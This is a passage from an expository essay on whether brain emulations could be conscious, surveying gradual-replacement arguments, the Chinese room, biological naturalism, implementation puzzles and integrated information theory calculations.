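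### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The argument assumes that the principle is false and tries to show that this leads somewhere implausible:

1. Suppose a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience because it is made of silicon.
2. Then there could be a series of systems that starts with the person and ends with the isomorph, in which each system has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last. Each chip responds to electrical and chemical signals exactly as the neuron did.
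3. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, so they all behave in the same way.
4. The first system has rich experience and the last has none. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
5. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the silicon isomorph is probably conscious after all.

Suppose surgeons make these replacements in a woman called Ana, starting with her visual system, while she watches a bright red bus go by.

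| What the surgeons have replaced | If experience stops suddenly | If experience fades | If experience stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visual neuron | Almost certainly bright red | Bright red, or very close to it | Bright red |
| Half the visual system | Bright red or no colour at all, depending on the cut-off | Perhaps a dull pink | Bright red |
| The whole visual system | Probably no colour, though she may still hear the engine | Little or no colour, though she may still hear the engine | Bright red |
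| The whole brain | Nothing | Nothing | Bright red |

Ana says the same thing in every row and column. With half her visual system replaced, she still says the bus is bright red and can match it to the right shade on a paint chart. If a belief is a state that plays a certain role in her thinking, she also believes she is seeing bright red, so only her experience could differ.

If her experience stopped suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between a full field of colour and none. The surgeons could then turn her colours on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. If they instead replaced the neuron a few molecules at a time, either her experience would fade or replacing a few molecules would end it suddenly. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a jump like this, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. The on-and-off switching is the least convincing part of this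 case. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that some researchers think ordinary experience comes in separate frames, with gaps that nobody notices.

If Ana's experience faded, at some stage she would see dull pink and sincerely report bright red. She would be wrong about nearly everything she was seeing, though wide awake and reasoning as well as ever. When experience fades in ordinary life, for example as we fall asleep, our thinking and behaviour change too. Chalmers concludes that Ana's experience would most likely stay the same throughout.

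Some critics compare the replacement argument to the old puzzle about heaps. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain must be a heap. The version in *What Is a Mind?* is more open to this comparison. It starts from the claim that replacing one chunk of the brain leaves experience the same, and infers that replacing every other chunk would too. Someone who thinks neurons are essential can reject that first claim. Chalmers doesn't rely on it. He allows that each replacement might dim Ana's experience slightly, but argues that a person with dimmed experience and unchanged thinking is too strange to believe in.

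### Could the patient know and be unable to say so?

Searle described another possibility in 1992. As the chips go in, the patient realises that she is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Her experience shrinks to nothing while her body goes on talking. If this happened to Ana, she would know that her experience was fading but be unable to say so.

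Chalmers replies that nothing in Ana's brain could be this knowledge. Her horror and her wish to cry out would be new mental states. But her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. Only a strong form of dualism would allow her beliefs to change so much with no change in how her brain works.

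Searle could say that the switch to silicon is itself the physical change behind the new beliefs. The chips would then have to turn the thought "what a bright bus" into "I'm going blind" without altering any of the processes by which she thinks. Chalmers finds this arbitrary, and it is a lot to accept just to avoid his conclusion.

### People who are wrong about what they see

People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, which might make it easier to accept that Ana is mistaken too. Chalmers answers that these patients' ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Ana's works perfectly.

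Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question. If Ana sees dull pink and judges that it is bright red, then her introspection is badly inaccurate, which sounds like an impairment. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a brain with normal functional organisation must be healthy. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair but suspects that Chalmers's argument can be repaired, because Ana's situation is obviously bizarre.

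However we define impairment, the cases differ in whether other people can detect the mistake. A man with Anton syndrome can't count the fingers a doctor holds up, but no test could reveal Ana's mistake. Anton syndrome therefore isn't a clear precedent for her. But this difference also weakens Chalmers's evidence that such mistakes don't happen, because if some people's experience had faded while their thinking and behaviour stayed the same, we would have no record of it.

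*The Singularity, Again*, by Richard Brown, describes a seminar at which the philosopher Jesse Prinz raised a related worry. An uploaded person would say that she was conscious, but an isomorph of a conscious person would say this even if it wasn't conscious. Chalmers held that we should take such reports at face value unless we have a specific reason to doubt them. Brown suggested a trial in which someone lives as an upload for a while, examines their experience carefully and then returns to their biological brain. But the upload would store the same memories whether or not it had felt anything, so the person's testimony afterwards wouldn't settle the matter. Chalmers is probably right that people would be convinced once they had friends with partly artificial brains, but they could still be wrong.

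### Might there be a threshold?

Small changes sometimes have large effects, as when slightly warmer weather melts a frozen pond. In 2024 Sebastián and Martínez used this idea to defend the possibility that experience stops suddenly. In their example, H is the vividness of a person's experience, L rises and falls with the number of active neurons, and H changes over time according to the equation

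dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

When L is 0, vividness can hold steady at 1. As L falls to −0.25, the steady level drops only to about 0.71. But below −0.25, the only steady level is zero, so losing one more neuron could make the person's experience collapse.

Mogensen replies that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. Even if it does, H passes through every value from 0.71 down to zero, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether this takes a millisecond or a month. Ana would still go through a stage of seeing dull pink while reporting bright red. Familiar thresholds also differ from Ana's because crossing them changes how something behaves. A melted pond no longer supports a skater, but Ana behaves the same on both sides of her threshold.

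### Is it always clear whether someone is conscious?

Mogensen resists the argument by supposing that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only a brain can have experiences. Halfway through the surgery, Ana's pattern is intact, but it is no longer clear that the thing in her head is a brain. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a statue of someone else. Similarly, Ana never sees dull pink, but at some point there is no fact about whether she sees bright red or experiences nothing. So she is never both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about what she is experiencing.

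If every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover, as some philosophers think, then Ana's experience does stop suddenly. Mogensen thinks even this would be less strange than Chalmers suggests. If someone keeps copying out a sentence about bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until there is no sentence left. In the same way, whatever carries Ana's experience could decay while the bus went on looking bright red to her.

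Ana's case is hard for Mogensen because the surgeons replace her visual neurons first. We might expect her to lose her sight but keep her hearing, in which case she would be definitely conscious but wrong about what she could see. To avoid this, Mogensen needs a form of holism in which each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. The sight of the bus and the sound of its engine then become indeterminate together.

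Chalmers accepts a version of holism, so he can't easily object. Others reject holism because of theories like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people might not be able to report this local activity. If so, even healthy people could have experiences they can't introspect, which would undermine Chalmers's assumption that rational people are generally right about their experience.

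Mogensen's reply shows that someone who thinks consciousness requires a living brain can resist the argument without treating Ana as deluded. But they have to accept holism and, on the main version of the reply, that there is sometimes no fact about whether anyone is having an experience. Chalmers doubts that consciousness can be indeterminate in this way. Mogensen answers that consciousness evolved through tiny steps, so a sharp line between the last unconscious animal and the first conscious one would be surprising.

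### Would the experiences be the same?

Even if fading is impossible, Ana's silicon isomorph might see blue where she sees red. The intermediate stages could then have colours between red and blue, and nobody would have to be wrong about how vivid their experience was. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument is meant to rule this out ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience).

The surgeons could stop the replacement at 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. Red and blue are so different that nobody could get from one to the other in ten steps too small to notice. So there must be two neighbouring stages at which the bus looks noticeably different in colour to Ana, although at most a tenth of her brain differs between them. Suppose that at the earlier stage the surgeons install the next tenth of the chips as a backup circuit, with a switch that controls whether the neurons or the chips are active.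 Each time they flip the switch, the bus changes colour for her. But her functional organisation is the same either way, so she notices nothing, even if she is staring at the bus.

Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading experience. He adds that the molecules in our own brains are constantly changing. If the colours we experience depended on such details, they might be changing now without our noticing.

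He admits that the argument has some small loopholes. It doesn't rule out a shift between two very similar reds, or a change at the edge of vision where Ana isn't paying attention. It also doesn't directly cover an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because the isomorph's circuits wouldn't work in her head. The surgeons could, however, test a version that ran at her speed.

A more serious problem is that noticing a change depends on memory. Ana's memory of how the bus looked a moment ago may depend on the circuit that the surgeons have just switched, in which case she would have nothing reliable to compare the new colour with. In 1995 Chalmers thought this switching argument was the stronger of his two, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the one about fading. The case that an emulation would have some experience is therefore better than the case that its experiences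 would be just like ours.

### Can anything else do a neuron's job?

Everything so far assumes that a chip could replace a neuron. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), where she argues that neurons do far more than fire, and that their signalling is closely tied to the processes that keep cells alive. Nitric oxide, for example, affects neurons by diffusing through brain tissue, without a synapse. ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, also acts as a signal between cells. Glial cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses. Neurons also change their own future responses, so a replacement would have to learn as the original neuron would have. A replacement that did all this at the right speed might have to be made of much the same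 materials as a neuron.

Chalmers can accept most of these details. If glial cells matter, the surgeons must replace them too. If no chip can do a neuron's job, silicon isomorphs don't exist, but the principle could still be true of any isomorphs that do. Cao agrees her case is compatible with organisational invariance. But if she is right, the principle might apply only to things very much like brains, and we couldn't use it to draw conclusions about computers.

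Some of Cao's examples are a bigger problem for Ana's surgeons than for an emulation. A chip surrounded by living cells would have to release real nitric oxide, because its neighbours respond to the gas. An emulation has no living neighbours, so it only has to calculate what the gas would do, though that might take an enormous amount of computation. Cao notes that simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a lot. In that case, emulation would be practical only if brains have scale separation.

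Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, credits Cao with changing his mind and goes further. He thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or Ana might raise her arm a millimetre higher than she would have. These differences add up as the surgeons continue, and he sees no reason to think her experience would be unaffected.

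Chalmers answers that a chip only has to match a neuron to within the neuron's own noise. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change whenever they are used, so small mismatches could compound.

They could, but Godfrey-Smith accepts that Ana's behaviour would then visibly drift along with her experience. If she lost much of her colour experience but still acted like an alert person with good eyesight, she would be as badly wrong about herself as before. Small differences in function therefore help his case only if experience depends on details that have little effect on behaviour. He thinks it may, because he suspects that electrical rhythms across large parts of the brain are essential to consciousness.

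### From replacement to a scanned brain

Ana's operation is only a way of comparing possible systems, so the argument also covers an emulation made from a scan, which would have no gradual history. If her fully silicon brain would be conscious, the principle implies that any other machine in the same state would be too, however it was built, as long as it matched her brain's organisation in enough detail. This doesn't settle whether the machine would be Ana.

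A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, includes an argument that doesn't involve gradual replacement. Suppose engineers have checked the small parts of an emulation against their biological counterparts, and the emulated person reports no difference in how things feel. One commenter argues that whatever makes people talk about consciousness must then be at work in the emulation too, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if copying the synapses had removed the original cause and replaced it with another that produced the same words. Another commenter objects that this guarantees only that the same synaptic signals cause the reports, and leaves open whether experience causes them.

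Another contributor asked what would happen if the engineers saved computing power by replacing groups of neurons with more efficient algorithms. This is a problem for Chalmers as well. The emulation might behave just as Ana does, but if the shortcuts changed its organisation enough, it would no longer be her isomorph, and the replacement argument would give us no reason to think it saw red.

Finally, a program running on an ordinary computer must really have the brain's organisation. After the surgery, Ana has billions of chips acting on one another. An ordinary computer has far fewer processors, which update the stored values for all the neurons in turn. Chalmers tries to connect the two cases by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons. Each person then takes over more neurons, keeping written notes of their states, until one person does everything with marks on paper. If the causal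 organisation survives these changes, his argument applies to the marks as much as to the chips. Chalmers also imagines replacing neurons one by one with devices that send their work by radio to a computer, until the computer runs the whole brain.

A critic can accept everything about Ana but object that her chips drive one another directly, while numbers in a computer's memory change only when a processor rewrites them. The program might therefore describe the brain's organisation without having it, as a simulated rainstorm describes rain without getting anything wet.

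## Could it merely simulate a mind?

The rainstorm comparison comes from John Searle, who used it against the idea that a machine could have a mind just by running the right program. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he adds that nobody expects to make milk or sugar by simulating lactation or photosynthesis. He regards thought as a biological product like these. If he is right, a program that tracked every neuron in a woman's brain would describe her thinking but would not itself think.

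Some simulations produce the real thing. Chandaria and colleagues describe a program that copies a desktop calculator down to its logic gates. If someone types in 2 + 2, the program answers 4, and it has really added the numbers. Chalmers similarly notes that a simulated computer is a computer. Digital money is also real money. A simulated storm isn't a storm, because a storm consists of moving air and water, which the simulation leaves out.

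The analogy therefore works only if thinking is more like raining than adding, which is the question in dispute. For intelligence in the behavioural sense, adding is clearly the better comparison, because an emulated accountant who fills in a tax return produces a real tax return. Understanding and experience are harder to classify. Seth points out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that expecting an emulation to be conscious, however detailed it is, assumes that consciousness is a matter of computation. He is right that the calculator example doesn't prove this assumption, but the storm example doesn't disprove it either.

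Some people answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. As Seth points out, this assumes that the simulated person can feel anything. Each side needs a separate argument about what minds are.

### The Chinese room and the water pipes

In his Chinese room argument, Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, going only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols that come in are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

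According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Searle also thinks the reply leads to the absurd conclusion that stomachs understand things, because at some level of description they process information too.

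The rulebook stands for a program by the AI researcher Roger Schank, which answered questions about simple stories and worked nothing like a brain. Critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a different program, which would copy the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understood a story. This "brain simulator" is effectively a brain emulation. The critics argued that if we denied that it understood the story, we would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker did.

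Searle found this an odd suggestion from supporters of AI, who had always said that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then changed his example so that the man operates a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close, and the answer eventually comes out of the pipes. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To the objection that they understand it together, he replies that the man could in principle memorise the layout and go through all the neuron firings in his imagination without understanding Chinese.

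Searle concludes that the brain simulator copies the wrong things about the brain. It copies the formal structure of the firings, meaning which ones follow which, but leaves out the brain's causal powers, above all its power to produce thoughts that are about something. Similarly, a hand-cranked model of a petrol engine may make the right movements in the right order, but it burns no fuel and couldn't pull a car. Searle argues that since water pipes can have the formal structure without any understanding, that structure can't be what gives the brain its powers.

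Searle leaves open the possibility that something without neurons could think. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might understand things, and that people might one day build a machine that does. He thinks only experiments could settle the question, just as only experiments could settle whether anything other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He denies only that a machine could understand just because of the program it runs.

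The water-pipe example is less persuasive than it looks, partly because its scale is so hard to imagine. Suppose a brain has 10¹¹ neurons and the man must update each one for every millisecond of simulated time. At one update a second, he would need about three million years to simulate one second of the Chinese speaker's thought. Our sense that nothing in the system understands Chinese comes from picturing a man with a few dozen taps.

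The man's failure to understand Chinese also doesn't show that nothing inside him understands it. His brain uses small differences between the images in his two eyes to work out how far away a cup is, though he may not know how to do that geometry. Searle finds it absurd to call the memorised program a second mind, because it would know only that one squiggle follows another. That fairly describes a rulebook for matching shapes, but an emulation would also copy whatever connects the Chinese word for hamburger to the speaker's memories of eating one. Searle would say that it copies only the form of those connections, but that reply assumes the conclusion his example is meant to support.

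Another oddity of Searle's example is that the valves open because the man has read an instruction, whereas in a brain one neuron's firing helps to cause the next. If the pipes were arranged so that pressure in one opened the valves of others, the man would be unnecessary, and the pipes would act on one another in the same pattern as the neurons. Searle would still deny that they understood anything, but he would have to argue that water is the wrong material, since nobody would be blindly following rules.

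Searle also discusses a case closer to the emulations people hope to build, in which a robot has a human brain's synapses programmed into its computer and behaves just like a person. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with thoughts, but says we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. It isn't clear that we should stop, because neuroscientists may one day account for everything a woman says in terms of ions crossing membranes, and nobody would then conclude that she had no thoughts.

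### A country that acts as a brain

In Block's 1978 example, the population of China runs the system, rather than a single man. People play the neurons, signalling to one another by two-way radio, and some of them also control an artificial body. The body might hold its jaw and complain of toothache, but Block doubts that the system as a whole would be in pain.

Searle's examples are mainly about understanding, while this one is about experience. It is harder for a functionalist to dismiss, because the people really do act on one another, as neurons do. If the country feels nothing, then the right causal organisation isn't enough for experience, and the objection applies to more than computer programs.

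However, the country would be a poor copy of a brain. About a billion people would have to stand in for 10¹¹ neurons, so each person would have to play a hundred of them, and a radio message takes seconds while a synapse takes milliseconds. Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that many bizarre systems of this kind fail to match a brain's timing or internal workings. They add that if one did match in every respect that mattered, its strangeness would be no argument against its being conscious. That seems right, since Block offers little argument beyond the strangeness. If Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement works, it would apply to the country too.

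### What might life contribute?

Searle never explained which causal powers produce understanding. Seth's version of biological naturalism is more specific, though it is about consciousness rather than understanding. It starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its guesses. Some of these guesses are about the body's own condition, such as its heart rate or blood oxygen, and mainly help keep the body within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. This would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas a coffee cup appears to have a shape and a position.

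Every cell also works to keep itself alive. A neuron continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, which a computer doesn't do. Biologists call this process autopoiesis, or self-production. Metabolism, the chemistry that powers this rebuilding, may be part of how neurons signal. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to stop harmful by-products of metabolism from building up.

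Seth connects cells with perception through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. A living thing has to stay within the narrow range of states in which it can survive. On Friston's account, it does this by keeping its free energy low, a quantity that under certain assumptions amounts to prediction error. Seth suggests that a cell maintaining itself and a brain perceiving a cup are in some physical sense doing the same thing. He acknowledges that researchers still argue about the principle and what this equivalence means.

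The other difference Seth stresses is time. An algorithm depends only on the order of its steps. He writes that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and it would still be the same computation. A cell can't pause like this, because it falls apart if its chemistry stops. Experience also seems to flow instead of jumping from one state to the next.

A more detailed emulation could include some version of each of these features.

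| Feature | What a finer emulation could include | What Seth could say is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Levels of oxygen, sugar and waste in every cell, and their effects on firing | The chemical reactions themselves |
| Self-maintenance | Simulated cells that repair themselves, and die if they fail | A machine that rebuilds its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped |
| Continuous time | Time steps too short to matter, running at the speed of a real body | Change that is continuous in itself, not a series of steps |

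The emulated woman might need simulated oxygen to stay awake, but the computer wouldn't need it to keep running. If her simulated heart stopped, the computer would go on calculating the consequences. Adding detail can't remove this difference, because the computer would still be running a program.

Seth sees something close to a contradiction in hoping to upload oneself into a very detailed simulation. If a model has to include fine biological detail, he argues, this suggests that something other than computation matters, in which case simulating the detail won't be enough. But detail can also matter simply because other parts of a system depend on it. Some old console games rely on quirks in the timing of the console's chips, and they run properly on an emulator that copies the timing as well as the instructions. Similarly, a neuron's waste-clearing spikes may matter to a person's thoughts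 only because other neurons respond to them, and an emulation could reproduce that.

Timing is the easiest of the three to supply, since engineers could synchronize an emulation with a robot body. The hardware would control that timing, and the program would be the same even if someone paused it for a year. Someone who thinks timing is essential to consciousness could therefore accept that a well-timed emulation was conscious but deny that its program alone made it so.

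Seth says that he has no conclusive argument for biological naturalism, and that it is a minority view. His account plausibly explains why human feelings are so closely tied to the body, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that nothing could feel without being alive. Seth separates these two ideas and finds the first easier to defend. He also observes that every system we know to be conscious is alive. This is some evidence that consciousness requires life, but the same reasoning would once have suggested that arithmetic does too, since everything known to do arithmetic was alive before the first calculating machines.

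Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth could accept much of this, because he doesn't insist on carbon. A robot that had to manage its own energy and repairs would really regulate itself, even though it wasn't biological, but it wouldn't produce itself as a cell does. He expects that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. He also allows that an apparently special property of living matter may turn out to be a pattern of organisation at a finer scale, which would make his view a kind of functionalism.

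According to a Sorbonne Université course handout that summarises a 2026 article by Godfrey-Smith, he does not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious. If that summary is accurate, he and a functionalist disagree mainly about whether a computer running an emulation does the same things as a brain.

### Does everything run every program?

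It is hard to separate what a computer does from how we describe it. The old calculating machine multiplies 6 by 4 by passing through five states, from (0, 4) to (24, 0). We could assign the same states to a burning candle, so that its height at noon stands for (0, 4), its height a minute later for (6, 3), and so on until four minutes past, when its height stands for (24, 0). Under this labelling, the candle has multiplied 6 by 4.

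In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this kind of labelling works for almost any object and any program. If he was right, computational functionalism has a serious problem. With a long enough list of labels, a candle would count as running an emulation of a human brain, so if running the right program is enough for consciousness, candles are conscious. Alternatively, what a candle computes depends on who labels its states. That is also a problem for functionalism, because a person's toothache doesn't depend on how anyone else describes her.

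In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle treated a similar point as a natural extension of the Chinese room. He had meant the room to show that "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", or that shuffling symbols doesn't give them meaning. He added that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", so nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one.

The usual reply is that a real calculator would also have given the right answer to other problems. If someone had set it to multiply 7 by 4, it would have reached 28. The candle has no such setting, and its labels fit only because somebody chose them afterwards.

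This reply leads to a puzzle that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. A machine that can only replay one fixed sequence of states doesn't meet the requirement. Attaching backup machinery that would take over if the input were different makes it meet the requirement, even if the input never differs and the backup never moves. But it is hard to believe that idle equipment could make the machine conscious.

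### What would count as the real thing?

Kanai and Ma try to answer Putnam, Maudlin and the storm analogy together. They first distinguish four relations that people tend to confuse when they call something a simulation.

| Relation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | Someone interprets the machine's states as standing for the target's | A forecasting computer and a storm |
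| Implementation | Some matching between physical and computational states holds for all the relevant inputs | A device that tracks a program, but only under a code an observer has devised |
| Intrinsic realisation | The matching holds, and the matched states are real divisions in the system that affect what it does | A calculator whose registers hold the numbers it adds |
| Duplication | The system has the same organisation and the same physical make-up | An artificial brain built from living neurons |

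Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends on intrinsic realisation, which requires more than external simulation but less than duplication. An emulated brain doesn't duplicate a biological one, and they think much of the storm analogy's appeal comes from treating this as if it settled whether the emulation realises the brain's organisation.

They test for intrinsic realisation by asking what would happen if someone interfered with the system's parts. Their example is a tiny machine that stores two bits, x and y, and outputs x. At each step it receives an input bit u and follows these rules, where ⊕ means that the result is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1:

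xₜ₊₁ = yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ

Suppose x starts at 0, y starts at 1, and the input is always 0. The output is then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If an engineer holds y at 0 from the start, the output is 0 every time.

A lookup table like Block's could store the right output for every series of inputs, but it would have no part corresponding to y that the engineer could hold at 0. A circuit with separate components for every step, and no feedback, would give the right outputs for as many steps as it had components, but the engineer would have to hold a whole row of them at 0 to get the same effect as holding y there. Only a machine with two lasting parts that respond as x and y do has the original's organisation, though the parts could be made of silicon or anything else stable enough. The candle fails completely, because no change to the wax has the effect that changing y should have.

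Let K(B) be the organisation that a brain intrinsically realises, and K(M) the organisation that a machine does. Suppose that some conscious property Q, such as being in pain, depends only on this organisation. By the theorem, if K(M) has the same structure as K(B), then Q(M) = Q(B), so the machine is in pain if the brain is. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. Their contribution is an account of what "the same organisation" means.

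No machine would match a brain exactly, so the argument also has an approximate version. Suppose the machine's organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε, and a small change in organisation changes experience by at most L times as much. Then the two experiences differ by less than Lε. Nobody knows how to measure either difference, or whether L is small enough to ensure that the experiences would be similar.

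Kanai and Ma show that "it's only a simulation" is not by itself a reason to deny that an emulation is conscious, because a machine can be a simulation to its users and also really have the organisation it simulates. The result is conditional. They don't claim that consciousness is computational, or that any existing computer has the organisation of a human brain. The result also doesn't imply that every simulation is conscious. A film of a brain, a stored connectome and a table of answers all fail the test.

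In their view, critics must now say which structure the emulation lacks. Seth can answer that it lacks self-maintenance, and they accept that if consciousness requires self-maintenance, a digital emulation without it would not be conscious. They ask him to explain what self-maintenance contributes that nothing else could. That is reasonable, but functionalists owe a similar explanation of why the organisation they favour is enough. Searle would reject the terms of the request, since he denies that any structure is enough without the right causal powers.

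They reply to Maudlin that a part counts only if it is helping to produce the system's current state, which excludes his idle backup. This rule works for the two-bit machine, which uses both bits at every step. It is harder to apply to a brain, where many neurons stay silent during any given experience. Some of these silent neurons may matter because they could have fired, and it isn't obvious how to count them while excluding the backup.

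Kanai and Ma also give no rule for choosing the right level of description, and the choice matters a great deal for an emulation. If an engineer changes the stored voltage of one simulated neuron, the others respond much as real neurons would, which suggests that the simulated neurons are real divisions in the machine. But a processor carries out every response, and a map of its transistors would look nothing like a brain. Integrated information theory does have such a rule, and its supporters use it to argue that an ordinary computer could emulate a brain perfectly without sharing its experience.

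## Does it matter what hardware the emulation runs on?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory, or IIT. Unlike Seth, they don't tie consciousness to life. They think a silicon machine could be conscious if its physical parts acted on one another in the right way, regardless of the program it ran. If they are right, two machines could run the same emulation of a woman's brain and give the same answers, even though only one had anything like her experience.

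### From experience to physical causes

IIT starts from experience itself, while most scientists who study consciousness look for the brain activity that accompanies it. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties they believe every possible experience has. Suppose a woman wakes up and sees a white wall and her bed. The experience exists for her, whether or not anyone else knows about it. It is specific, since the wall looks white and not green. It is a single whole, since she doesn't see the left half of the room separately from the right half. It has definite limits, since it includes the wall in front of her but not the one behind her. It also has structure, since she experiences her body as on the bed and the bed as in the room.

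They then turn each property into a physical requirement. By physical existence they mean cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. A conscious system must have this power over itself ("intrinsically") and as a whole that doesn't reduce to separate parts. They conclude that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within such a system.

The theory therefore applies to the circuit rather than the program. A program specifies only which computational state follows which, and engineers can build many different circuits that run it.

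The step from experience to physics is open to doubt. Even if we undeniably see a room as a whole, it doesn't follow that whatever produces the experience must be irreducible by one particular mathematical measure. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an "inference to a good explanation", so its strength depends on how well the theory explains and predicts.

### Phi in a machine with two parts

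The measure is φₛ, or "small phi". Roughly, it is how much of a system's power over itself would be lost if someone cut the system at its weakest point. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, define the loss as

φ = p × log₂(p ÷ p′)

where p is the probability that the system's present state leads to a particular next state, and p′ is the probability of the same next state after the cut. A cut replaces the signals along a connection with coin tosses.

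Two units, A and B, each copy the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, written (1, 0), the next state must be (0, 1).

1. With the machine intact, the probability of (0, 1) is 1.
2. If we cut the connection from B to A, A's next state becomes a coin toss. The probability of (0, 1) falls to ½, and the loss is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit.
3. If we cut both connections, the probability falls to ¼, and the loss is 2 bits.
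4. To find the weakest point, we divide each loss by the largest loss possible for that cut, which is one bit per connection. Both cuts score 1, and the theory's rule for ties selects the larger loss, 2 bits.
5. We repeat the calculation backwards, asking what must have caused (1, 0), and again get 2 bits. φₛ is the smaller of the two results, so it is 2.

Two other machines go through the same states from the same start but score zero.

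| Rule | States from (1, 0) | Weakest cut | φₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) ... | Cutting both connections loses 2 bits | 2 |
| Each unit reverses its own state | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) ... | Separating the units loses nothing | 0 |
| A reverses its own state, and B copies A | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) ... | Cutting B's influence on A loses nothing, because it has none | 0 |

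Someone who watched only these runs couldn't tell the machines apart. But if we switched both units on, the first machine would stay at (1, 1), the second would go to (0, 0) and the third to (0, 1). IIT counts such differences even if nobody ever switches both units on.

Larger systems can be cut in more places. Marshall and colleagues scored networks of four noisy units. When the units were evenly connected, φₛ was about 0.34. When three were closely linked and the fourth only loosely attached, φₛ was about 0.06, because cutting off the fourth unit lost little.

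The theory also has a rule for where a conscious system, or "complex", ends. A set of units is a complex only if its φₛ is higher than that of any overlapping set. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, three units together score 0.13, but two of them score 0.17 on their own, so the third is left out. The same rule determines whether the units are neurons, groups of neurons or something smaller. A second quantity, capital Φ, is the sum of the integrated information in all the causes and effects that groups of units have within a complex, and in the ways these overlap. According to the theory, Φ is the amount of consciousness, and the structure formed by these causes, effects and overlaps is what the experience is like.

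### A computer that copies its target exactly

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated information theory to compare a small target system with a computer that simulates it. The target has four units, P, Q, R and S, each of which is on or off. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains how the computer works. Four registers store the states of the units, and other registers store the program, a table of what each state of the target leads to. A multiplexer circuit uses the current state and the table to find the next state, which is held in a buffer until a clock lets the registers update.

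| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| Sequence of states | Its own | The same, indefinitely |
| Is the whole integrated? | Yes, it is one complex | No, φₛ = 0 |
| Consciousness according to IIT | One complex with high Φ for its size | 24 separate complexes, each with Φ of 6 or less |

If we count eight updates as one step, the computer emulates the target even in Sandberg and Bostrom's strict sense, because it goes through the same states by the same rule.

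The scores differ because of how the computer's parts are connected. The register for P can affect the register for Q only through the multiplexer and the buffer, and the other registers' influence must pass through the same bottleneck. The clock may matter too. If it controls the other parts and none of them affects it, it is like unit A in the last row of the earlier table, and this alone would give the whole computer a score of zero.

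The team also simulated a target that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. Its cause-effect structure was very different from the previous target's, but the computer simulating it still broke up into much the same kind of small complexes.

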